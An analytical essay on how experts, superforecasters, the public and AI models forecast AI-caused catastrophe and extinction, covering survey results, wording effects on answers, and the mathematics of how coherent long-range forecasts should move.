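The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey its members every month until 2028. LEAP tracks the beliefs of experts, superforecasters and the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The early surveys included 339 experts: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 Americans from the general public. The institute reweights the public's answers to match the national population.

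Arvind Narayanan advises the panel and considers it extremely valuable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, he and Kapoor explain that they object to putting probabilities on existential risk, not to forecasting in general.

The panel's ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included questions about catastrophe, defined as more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by the end of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts under two scenarios, one in which AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then. The first row below assumes neither scenario.

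| Median expert forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the effect of rapid progress as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the rapid figure is more than twelve times the slow one. The exact 2030 ratio means little, because few people can tell one chance in 1,250 (0.08%) from one in 3,000. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether the death toll could reach 10%, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

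The first row implies an oddly constant risk of about 0.07% a year until 2030, 0.09% a year from then until 2050 and 0.06% a year for the rest of the century. Yet in a survey a few weeks earlier, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, most likely around 2050. If powerful AI is the main danger, the yearly risk should rise when it arrives. Individual forecasts may well peak then, and the medians may smooth out those peaks because people expect AGI at different times. Or people may just give bigger numbers for longer periods.

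In 2025, the average expert on the panel gave 23% for rapid progress by 2030 and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for something in between. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question asked experts how panelists would vote in 2030, not how likely they thought each scenario was. An expert who considers rapid progress impossible might still expect a fifth of her colleagues to say it had happened, and would then answer 20%. It is therefore not valid to treat the figures as probabilities and infer that the risk by 2100 in the middle scenario is about 4.4%, the value needed to produce the overall 5%. The institute corrected its description of the figures in November 2025.

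The institute's summary gives no superforecaster median for the 10% catastrophe, but it does give one for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put the probability of that at 70%, experts at 62% and the public at 35%. In 2022, superforecasters gave much lower risks than experts. Their higher figure here doesn't necessarily mean that this has reversed for larger catastrophes, because someone can expect a single accident to kill 50 people and still think the death of 800 million extremely unlikely.

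Another expert study produced higher probabilities by using a lower threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Westerman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks they rated. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, about 0.01% of humanity, or cost more than $100 billion.

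It is also unclear what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. LEAP's median expert attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Forecasters who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming part of every possible route to disaster. If terrorists use a chatbot to help make a virus that causes a pandemic, for example, one forecaster might blame AI and another the terrorists. The AI forecast could therefore rise as people use AI for more things, even if the world became no more dangerous.

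The 2022 tournament offers a rough way to convert a forecast of catastrophe into one of extinction. Its AI experts thought an AI catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction from AI, and its superforecasters thought it was nearly six times as likely. If similar ratios apply to the 2026 experts, their 5% for catastrophe corresponds to roughly 1% for extinction. This is only a guess, because a different group might have quite different views about how hard it is to kill the last survivors.

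### How much did the panel move in nine months?

By June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had published only one reading of LEAP's catastrophe forecast, so readers couldn't yet tell whether the forecast had changed. The first question LEAP repeated was how much AI will affect society by 2040. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Panelists used a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels, and an expected level was calculated from those probabilities.

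| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. Superforecasters' most common choice for the likeliest outcome changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

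These answers seem less steady than the averages. In nine months, a quarter of the panel moved their answers by more than one level, which is the gap between electricity and agriculture. Some of this change is probably noise, since few people can remember how they divided up 100% the summer before. The institute would have to ask again after a week or two to find out how much is noise.

This is only indirect evidence about extinction forecasts, because the scale measures how much AI will matter, not whether it will do harm. A cure for ageing and a war of extermination could both reach level 10. The question also stops at 2040. Even if only extinction could reach level 10, a change in its probability would barely move the expected level. Suppose a panelist raises her estimate of extinction by 2040 from 1% to 5%, taking the extra four percentage points from level 8. Her expected level rises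 by 0.08, so she counts among the 74% who stayed put, although she now thinks extinction is five times as likely.

### AI models as forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website that publishes forecasts made by AI models. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four highest-scoring models on an index of general ability, with at most one from each model family. It weights them equally and reports their median as the headline figure. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the system runs every week. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds and gives its probabilities with a short explanation.

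The institute argues that models can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired and that the best of them now forecast about as well as superforecasters. AIRO has a separate forecast for human disempowerment. These were its first forecasts of catastrophe, next to those of LEAP's experts:

| Catastrophe | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AIRO, 10 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
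| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| Any cause, by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Any cause, by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

AIRO's forecasts and the experts' are close for 2030 and then diverge. AIRO's figures imply a yearly risk of about 0.3% between 2030 and 2050, three times what the experts' figures imply, and about 0.13% a year after that. The implied yearly risk has a clear peak in AIRO's figures but not in the experts' medians.

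The first four models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, which is the average of the middle two forecasts. Since neither of those could be above 7.5%, both must have been at least 4.5%, so Opus 5 was well below the other three. A panel drawn from two companies may agree more than a broader one would, because each company probably trains its models in similar ways.

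However, models from many companies give similar answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers one of AI Impacts' direct questions about extinction or disempowerment, which set no deadline. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

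That agreement is weak evidence about the world. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably echo what people have written, including published surveys, and the models mentioned experts, polls, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations. AIRO's models can also look up human forecasts while they work, so their forecasts aren't independent of human ones, though the models may be doing something more sophisticated than averaging.

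### News, noise and new models

AIRO's forecast for 2050 dropped soon after the launch. On 23 September, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reported that the forecast chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 was below 5%, down from 6% on 10 September. The forecast for 2030 was still below 0.5%, and the one for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 was still 8.5%. Harford gives no reason for the drop, and AIRO can't have run more than two or three times in those thirteen days.

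The drop could come from a new model in the group that attributed less of the same total to AI, or from random variation. It doesn't look like a response to news, because AI accounted for most of the 8.5%, so reassuring news about AI should have lowered the total as well.

Kauk's results suggest that random variation is large. He asked every model the question five times on the same day, with the same wording and no web access. Only 54% of the variation in single answers came from lasting differences between models and their settings, and the rest was chance. His figures imply that the same model's answer typically varies by about four percentage points from one run to the next. AIRO's models do research before they answer, which could make their answers more or less variable, but chance could easily produce a one-point drop in the median of four.

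Replacing a model can change the median forecast even if no model changes its answer. Suppose the two middle forecasts for 2050 were both 6%. If a new model with the same forecast as Opus 5 replaced GPT-6 Astra, the four forecasts would be 1.5%, 1.5%, 6% and 6%, and the median would fall to 3.75%. If a new model with the same forecast as GPT-6 Astra replaced Opus 5, the median would rise to 6.75%. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 by November, so the group has probably changed at least once since the launch.

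Kauk reports that newer models don't give systematically higher or lower risk estimates, so routinely replacing old models shouldn't create a trend in AIRO's forecast. But the typical estimate rose with price, from 7% for a model that costs $0.03 per million input tokens (the units of text that models read) to 13.2% for one that costs $16. AIRO's forecast could therefore rise over time if the most capable models become more expensive.

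The institute could separate these effects fairly easily by running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks. The gap between their answers in the same week would be the effect of the replacement. Changes in the old model's answers over those weeks would come from news or chance, and several runs on the same day would show how much was chance. AIRO already publishes each model's forecast separately, so readers can at least follow one model until it leaves the group.

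A new model can also raise the forecast if it is better than people expected. AIRO asks its models how much the risk would rise if AI abilities in six months turned out to be at the 75th percentile of the models' own forecasts. In September, the estimate was a factor of 1.42, which would raise the forecast for 2030 from 0.47% to about 0.67%. This estimate may be unreliable, because *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the models of about a year earlier were much worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones.

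### The personal estimates of September 2026

Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on social media in early September that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported on 9 September that such statements from Anthropic's researchers had shaken the world. It also quoted Jacob Coxon, who wrote that no other human activity was as dangerous.

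Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. As Harford reports it, Hinton gave no deadline, so his 10% supports the size of Hubinger's number more than its date. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes another supporter, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano was describing disempowerment and did not give a probability.

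Hubinger's forecast covers the decade ending in September 2036, and neither LEAP nor AIRO has a forecast for that date. A straight line between their forecasts for 2030 and 2050 gives about 0.8% for LEAP's experts and 2% for AIRO's models. Hubinger's number is at least twelve times the experts' and five times the models', and it is for a much worse outcome. If extinction is only about a fifth as likely as catastrophe, as the 2022 ratios suggest, his number is more than sixty times the median expert's.

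The belief that powerful AI will arrive soon explains only part of that gap. Even assuming rapid progress by 2030, the experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2036 at about 2%. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what very capable AI would do, as it was between the two sides in 2023.

The median would also look the same if a fifth of the panel agreed with Hubinger. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Headlines, by contrast, overrepresent high estimates, because an Anthropic researcher who put the risk at 0.3% would not have made the news.

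When it launched AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute similarly compared a 25% chance of extinction within a few decades, an estimate it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with the experts' 2% by 2050. The 2% is for a catastrophe that most people would survive, so the difference on extinction itself is even larger.

Hubinger's post doesn't seem to have raised AIRO's forecasts. The models' first forecasts came two days after the news broke, and their forecast for 2050 had fallen by 23 September. This may be reasonable, because the post was evidence of one well-informed person's beliefs and contained no new finding about AI.

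### Have experts become less worried since 2022?

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, and LEAP's experts gave 5% in 2026. The newer group seems to be less pessimistic in general, since its forecast for a catastrophe from any cause was also lower, at 10% compared with 20%. The two AI figures are therefore probably not evidence that experts' fears halved, which would be surprising after four years of rapid progress in AI.

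LEAP has over ten times as many experts as answered the tournament's question on AI extinction. More than half of LEAP's experts are economists or policy specialists, while many of the tournament's experts were already interested in existential risk.

The wording changed too. The tournament counted the people an event killed, while LEAP's definition, read literally, includes everyone who dies in a five-year period, and about 4% of people die of ordinary causes in that time. This makes LEAP's definition easier to meet, which should have made the 2026 forecasts slightly higher.

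AIRO's first forecasts for 2100, 12.3% for AI and 19% for any cause, are close to the experts' 12% and 20% from 2022. The tournament's results are easy to find online, and a model could well have used them as a starting point, though the match may be a coincidence.

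## How much does the wording of the question change the answer?

In one survey, the median forecast of extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when researchers asked the same people the question in a different form. Most wording effects are far smaller, but even the modest ones are about as large as the changes that surveys and forecasting sites have recorded over several years.

### Percentages and odds

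The organisers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. At first they answered in percentages, and the results looked reasonable. Their 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 was between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered whether the tournament had taught the organisers anything, since random people on the internet gave such similar numbers.

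The team then showed the same pool of people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). This time people had to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Median forecast of extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
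| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The format and the examples changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each mattered. Being asked a second time may also have led people to think their first answer was wrong.

The format could matter because very small numbers are awkward to write as percentages. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might type 1% to express that, whereas 1 in 30 million would be 0.0000033%. People also generally find a 5% chance less alarming than a 1 in 20 chance, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), so someone with a fixed sense of a small danger might give a lower number in odds. But that finding is about how people react to numbers they read, and it's hard to believe that such a reaction could account for a 600,000-fold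 difference.

There is better evidence that the examples mattered. In a follow-up, the team removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that was left. Karger said this could mean that they had no real sense of small probabilities, or that they were only trying to say the risk was very low. In the second case, their answers would mostly depend on where the list ended. People who answer 1% because it is the lowest whole percentage above zero may also mean only that the risk is very low.

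Examples can also improve a forecast. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. The lightning figure helped because stings and lightning are both rare accidents that kill one person at a time. It is much less clear that extinction from AI is comparable to such accidents, and examples of fairly common dangers, such as fatal car crashes, might have raised the answers instead of lowering them. The 1 in 30 million estimate is therefore no more trustworthy than the 2% estimate.

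Separating the effect of the answer format from the effect of the examples would require four randomly assigned groups: percentages with and without examples, and odds with and without examples. As of September 2024, Karger's team had not repeated even the original test with superforecasters or domain experts, and nobody appears to have published such a test since.

A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect in those groups, because most of the experts had already settled on a number and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. Grace and colleagues make a similar guess about AI researchers, noting that those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers. Both guesses are plausible, but even a much smaller effect could change the results a lot. If odds and examples lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000,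 the medians would be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, and the two groups would almost agree.

Well-informed people can also have strange ideas of what counts as a low probability. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI and would lean towards a lower risk of extinction, which she put at about 15%.

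Surveys of the public can produce very different results even when they seem to ask about the same thing. In a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, US respondents gave a median probability of around 15% for human extinction from AI by 2100, over seven times the 2% from the sample of college graduates. The most common answer in the Rethink Priorities survey was about 1%, so many people in both samples may have had similar views of the risk.

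*Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a discussion of the institute's plans, describes some possible remedies. One is to ask first for a rough range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a number within it. Another is to show people what their answers imply and let them revise. For example, someone who gives 1% to extinction from biological causes and 0.8% to extinction from natural pandemics would see that her answers attribute 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics. A contributor to the discussion suspects that people say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% much more often than the reverse. If so, medians for very unlikely events are too high.

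Karger's team has started testing ways of asking about rare events with known frequencies. He said early results from a few hundred people favoured some methods over others but might not hold up. A method that works for lightning could still fail for AI, where forecasters have no data to correct a bad guess.

### Three wordings in one survey

In their 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked each person one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment."

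| Cause named in the question | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the probability for loss of control should not be higher than the probability for AI advances in general. Yet the mean answer to the question about control was 3.2 percentage points higher. No individual researcher contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both questions. But random allocation makes the groups comparable, and the gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The question about control also had the higher mean in the 2022 survey.

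Naming a specific danger may have made it easier to imagine. Some researchers may also have read the second question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans could not control AI, and that probability could reasonably be higher. The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect because answers cluster at 5% and 10%. The mean rose by only a fifth.

Adding a deadline made surprisingly little difference. The mean estimate for the next 100 years was 89% of the mean for all time, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Researchers may believe that almost all of the danger will come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

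A less obvious inconsistency involves the survey's broader question, which asked researchers to split 100% among five outcomes. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%. It should have been at least as high as the figures in the table, because that outcome includes extinction as well as other disasters, and the question assumes that human-level AI will arrive. Differences between respondents can't explain this inconsistency, since most researchers answered both the broad question and one of the narrow ones.

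A few respondents may have thought permanent disempowerment was bad but not extremely bad. A more likely reason for the difference is that the broad question made people divide their probability among five outcomes, whereas the direct questions each asked about only one. Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians but overstates how closely the means agree.

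Wording had an even larger effect on dates. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, yet researchers put the date for machines taking over every *occupation* at 2116, 69 years later than their date for every *task* (2047). That gap is five times as large as the amount their date for tasks shifted between 2022 and 2023.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions got different answers. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have reminded people how much physical work there is.

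### Does Metaculus contradict itself?

In July 2025, forecasters on the main Metaculus question gave human extinction by 2100 a 0.3% chance. Forecasts on a set of related questions, the Ragnarök series, implied a much higher chance that the population would fall by 95%. That chance was 12.16% using the ordinary community prediction and 3.66% using an aggregate that gave more weight to users with good records. If both figures come from the same date, the method of combining forecasts alone changed the answer by a factor of 3.3.

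The probability of a 95% fall in population is not forecast directly but calculated by multiplying the answers to three kinds of question: how likely a catastrophe is, how likely each cause is to be responsible, and how likely a catastrophe from that cause is to reach 95%. The starting point is Tamay's (2018) question, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, which is about a fall within any five years. In August 2025 its 398 forecasters gave 35%. On the follow-up questions, the forecast chance of reaching 95% was 22% for an AI catastrophe, 1% for a climate disaster, and 23.9% for a catastrophe from "other" causes.

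For AI, the October 2025 forecast of a 27% share completes the chain:

35% × 27% × 22% ≈ 2.1%

With the 40% share from early 2025, the result is 3.1%. Repeating this for every cause and adding the results gives the total.

It is hard to get 12.16% from the August numbers. Even if every catastrophe were as likely to reach 95% as those from "other" causes, the total would be only 35% × 23.9%, or 8.4%. Nuclear war or engineered pathogens would need much higher figures to make up the difference, so the 12.16% probably comes from older forecasts. It could also be too high because a different group answers each question, so the medians for the causes can add up to more than 100%.

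The 3.66% almost certainly predates the 0.3%, because Metaculus retired the weighted aggregate in November 2024. In September 2023, that aggregate's near-extinction forecasts for AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear war added up to 3.52%, so the 3.66% may well date from about then. If so, the two figures seem to contradict each other partly because the forecasts were made nearly two years apart.

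The outcomes also differ, because a 95% fall in population would leave hundreds of millions of people alive. The forecasts could both be right if one in 12 near-extinctions, or one in 40 on the higher figure, went on to kill everybody. One in 40 is hard to defend, because AI accounted for most of the near-extinction risk in the weighted forecasts, and an AI that had killed 95% of humanity would seem to have a fair chance of killing the rest.

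The same goes for another Metaculus question, on which forecasters put the existential risk from AGI at between 9.3% and 50%, depending on when AGI arrives. Even 9.3% is 31 times the extinction forecast, but existential catastrophe includes outcomes that leave many people alive. The forecasts also assume that AGI arrives.

Other pairs of forecasts are logically inconsistent. At one point Metaculus showed a 1% chance that more than 95% of people would be killed by 2100 and a 2% chance that humans would be extinct by then. Extinction would mean that more than 95% of people had died, so no one could reasonably hold both views. But two groups of forecasters can produce such a pair without anyone making a mistake, if the people who answer the extinction question are more worried. Only forecasts from people who answered both questions could show whether individuals were inconsistent.

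### A million deaths or a hundred billion dollars

The 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Its 272 experts divided their probability for each of 24 AI risks among five levels of harm. They gave AI with dangerous capabilities the highest chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, at 21.5%. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by the same year at 0.3%.

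Most of that 70-fold difference probably comes from how catastrophe was defined. The panel's definition required the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people. The Delphi study's definition required a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or severe enough damage to democracy or privacy. The Chernobyl disaster would qualify, since Carlsmith's estimate of its cost is several times the $100 billion threshold.

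The study acknowledges that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that the entries on the top level of its scale may not be equally bad. A permanent worldwide dictatorship, for example, might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. The study also cautions that small changes to the scale could have moved individual risks above or below 10%. The figures are means, so a worried minority can raise them. The 24 risks also overlap, so adding them up would count some harms twice. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon, for instance, could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

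Press coverage can make such differences look like a trend. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* states the study's definition correctly, but it mentions that an earlier tournament put extinction from AI this century near 3%. A hurried reader could conclude that experts' estimates had more than tripled and that the deadline had moved up by 70 years. The 3% was only the AI experts' median, and the superforecasters' median was far lower.

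The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows the effect of the disaster's size more cleanly, because the same group answered about two sizes of disaster by 2050. The median forecast was 2% for the death of a tenth of humanity and 62% for a much smaller disaster. AIRO's models also forecast several sizes of disaster, the smallest being a thousand deaths or a loss of a billion pounds, according to Harford.

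### Wording effects next to changes over time

Log-odds make it possible to compare these effects with movements in the forecasts themselves.

| What changed | From | To | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wording or definition** | | | |
| Public, AI extinction: percentages, then odds with examples | 2% | 1 in 30 million | −13.3 |
| Expert panel, by 2050: a tenth of humanity, then 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2% | 62% | +4.4 |
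| AI researchers, 2023 mean: one of five outcomes, then a direct question | 9% | 16.2% | +0.7 |
| AI researchers, 2023 mean: AI advances, then inability to control AI | 16.2% | 19.4% | +0.2 |
| **Time, with the same question** | | | |
| Metaculus, extinction from any cause, March 2024 to July 2025 | 2% | 0.3% | −1.9 |
| Tournament's AI experts, AI extinction, first to last stage in 2022 | 6% | 3% | −0.7 |
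| Metaculus, AI extinction, during 2025 | 1% | 2% | +0.7 |
| AI researchers, mean for "extremely bad", 2022 to 2023 | 14% | 9% | −0.5 |

Changing the threshold shifted the answer more than twice as much as the largest change over time, and the test with odds shifted it seven times as much. Even the choice between a direct question and a list of five outcomes mattered about as much as most of the recorded changes in opinion. The researchers' median stayed the same from 2022 to 2023 on each wording, but someone who compared the first wording in 2022 with the second in 2023 would report that fear of extinction had doubled, from 5% to 10%.

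A trend in the forecasts is believable only if the outcome, deadline, answer format and method of combining them stay the same. It's also better to ask the same people each time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests this may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

Organisers who need to change a question can run the old and new versions side by side for one round. Grace and colleagues did this with a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research. They added an example about bias in AI models to the definition and gave each version to different people. They found no significant difference, so they could combine the answers and continue the series. If the answers had differed significantly, they could have adjusted for the difference.

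A badly worded question can still show a trend if the wording distorts answers equally in every round. If a format makes all answers ten times too high, a real doubling of the risk people perceive will still appear as a doubling. But a format can also hide changes. A person whose private estimate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 may answer 1% both times, because she uses 1% to mean "very unlikely" on a percentage scale. The reported percentages could then stay flat while people's actual estimates fell a hundredfold, and they would show rising estimates much more readily than falling ones.

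## How much should a good long-range forecast move?

A coherent forecaster who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 2% today must expect her forecasts for next year and for 2050 to average 2% as well. She can still expect her forecast to move a lot in the meantime, and she can even know which way the next small change will probably go.

### Today's forecast is the average of tomorrow's

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 2% and is waiting for a report on AI safety. She thinks there is a 10% chance the report will be alarming and raise her forecast to 11%, and a 90% chance it will be reassuring and lower it to 1%. Her average forecast after reading it is 10% × 11% + 90% × 1%, which is 2%. If the average came to 3%, she would already have reason to forecast 3%.

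The rule constrains only the average revision. In this example, her forecast will probably fall, but a rise would be nine times as large as a fall. Mathematicians call a sequence of forecasts that follows this rule a martingale. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) connects this property to calibration and proposes a way to test for it. A good forecaster's revisions should average zero, and one revision shouldn't help predict another. The test needs a collection of forecasts because a single forecast can be compared with only one outcome.

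In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith applied the rule to a pattern he had noticed in others and in himself. When an impressive new AI model comes out, many people become much more worried about extinction. That makes sense if the model was better than they expected. But someone who already expects much better models by 2030, and expects to be frightened when she sees them, should raise her forecast now.

The rule also limits how likely a large rise can be. Suppose our forecaster gives a probability *q* to ever reaching 20%. Her forecast can't go below zero in the other cases, so her average is at least *q* × 20%. That average has to equal 2%, so *q* can't be more than 10%. By the same reasoning, she should give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 4%. If she sees a 30% chance of being at 20% in ten years, her forecast today should be at least 6%.

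Carlsmith uses this to challenge people who dismiss the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should be at least 99% sure that her estimate will never reach 10%. Many people who give such low numbers would probably hesitate to say that.

### How much movement to expect in total

One measure economists use for a forecast's total movement is the sum of its squared changes. Let *p* be today's forecast and *p′* the next one. Since the average of *p′* is *p*, the average squared change is the average of *p′*² minus *p*². Adding these up over all the steps cancels everything except the average square of the last forecast and the square of the first. The last forecast is either 0 or 1, and squaring leaves both unchanged, so its average square equals its average, which is *p*. The expected total is therefore *p* − *p*², or *p*(1−*p*).

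*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) illustrates this with two coin tosses. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the tosses land heads and then tails, the forecast goes from 25% to 50% to 0%, and the squared changes add up to 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops straight to 0%, for a total of 1/16. Averaged over the four possible sequences, the total is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

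For a forecast of 2%, the expected total of squared changes is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, or 196 if changes are measured in percentage points. If all the evidence comes at the end, the forecast has a 98% chance of dropping to 0%, a squared change of 4, and a 2% chance of jumping to 100%, a squared change of 9,604. Almost all of the expected movement then comes from the cases where humanity dies out, and survivors would see hardly any.

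At the other extreme, evidence might arrive so gradually that the forecast moves up or down one percentage point at a time. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* calculates that a forecast would then take an average of 2,500 steps to get from 50% to either 0% or 100%, and 99 steps from 1%. From 2%, the average would be 196 steps, or about 132 for forecasts that end at zero. These averages are misleading for low forecasts because a few very long paths dominate them. Half of all forecasts that start at 1%, for example, would reach zero on the first step.

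A reader of that post objected that nobody knows whether evidence about AI will arrive gradually. If the only evidence were the disaster itself, sometime in the next ten years, a forecaster at 50% would typically lower her forecast by about a tenth of a percentage point per week and make a large change only if the disaster happened. The author and the reader agreed that both models obey the averaging rule but disagreed about how many useful facts a typical person learns about AI in a week, which is an empirical question.

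The squares of the recorded changes in Metaculus's forecast of extinction from any cause, from 2019 to 2025, add up to only 2.3 squared percentage points. A forecast that starts at 1% should accumulate 99 by the time the answer is known. Most of the 99 could still come late or all at once, so the low total isn't a sign of neglect. But the measure is a poor guide to small probabilities, because a fall from 2% to 0.3% counts as trivial.

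### A forecast that never moves

A forecaster who says 2% every year until the question closes, and only then learns the answer, satisfies the rule. Her forecast doesn't change before the close. At the close, it has a 98% chance of falling by 2 points and a 2% chance of rising by 98, which averages to zero.

A forecaster who keeps saying 2% might be skilful. Someone with a 2% chance of winning a lottery drawn in 2100, for example, should say 2% until the draw, because nothing that happens earlier affects it. But the forecaster might also have typed a number in 2026 and never thought about it again, and we can't tell which from the forecasts alone.

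Too much movement is easier to detect than too little. According to Augenblick and Rabin, a single forecast history can move so much that a coherent forecaster would almost never produce it, but it can't move so little that the same is true. For a coherent forecast starting at 2%, there is at most a 5% chance that the squared changes will exceed 20 times their expected total, which would take about 39 swings of ten percentage points each. In practice, forecasters tend to move too much. Among more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than the gain in certainty justified. This is a reason not to consider an extinction forecast good just because it moves a lot.

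### What surviving does to the number

Extinction could happen in any year, unlike a lottery with a fixed draw, so each year of survival removes some of the risk. Suppose the chance of extinction before 2100 is 2% at the end of 2026 and the risk is constant over the remaining 73 years, at about 0.028% a year. If nothing else changes, the forecast should fall to about 1.4% by the start of 2050, when 50 years remain, and to 0.3% by 2090.

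This steady decline is consistent with the averaging rule because a tiny chance each year of a jump to 100% balances the near-certain small fall. The forecast falls because less time is left, not because the yearly risk has dropped. A site that shows whole percentages would display 2% until about 2045. For the Metaculus question, the same effect would have lowered a forecast of 1% in July 2019 to 0.92% by October 2025.

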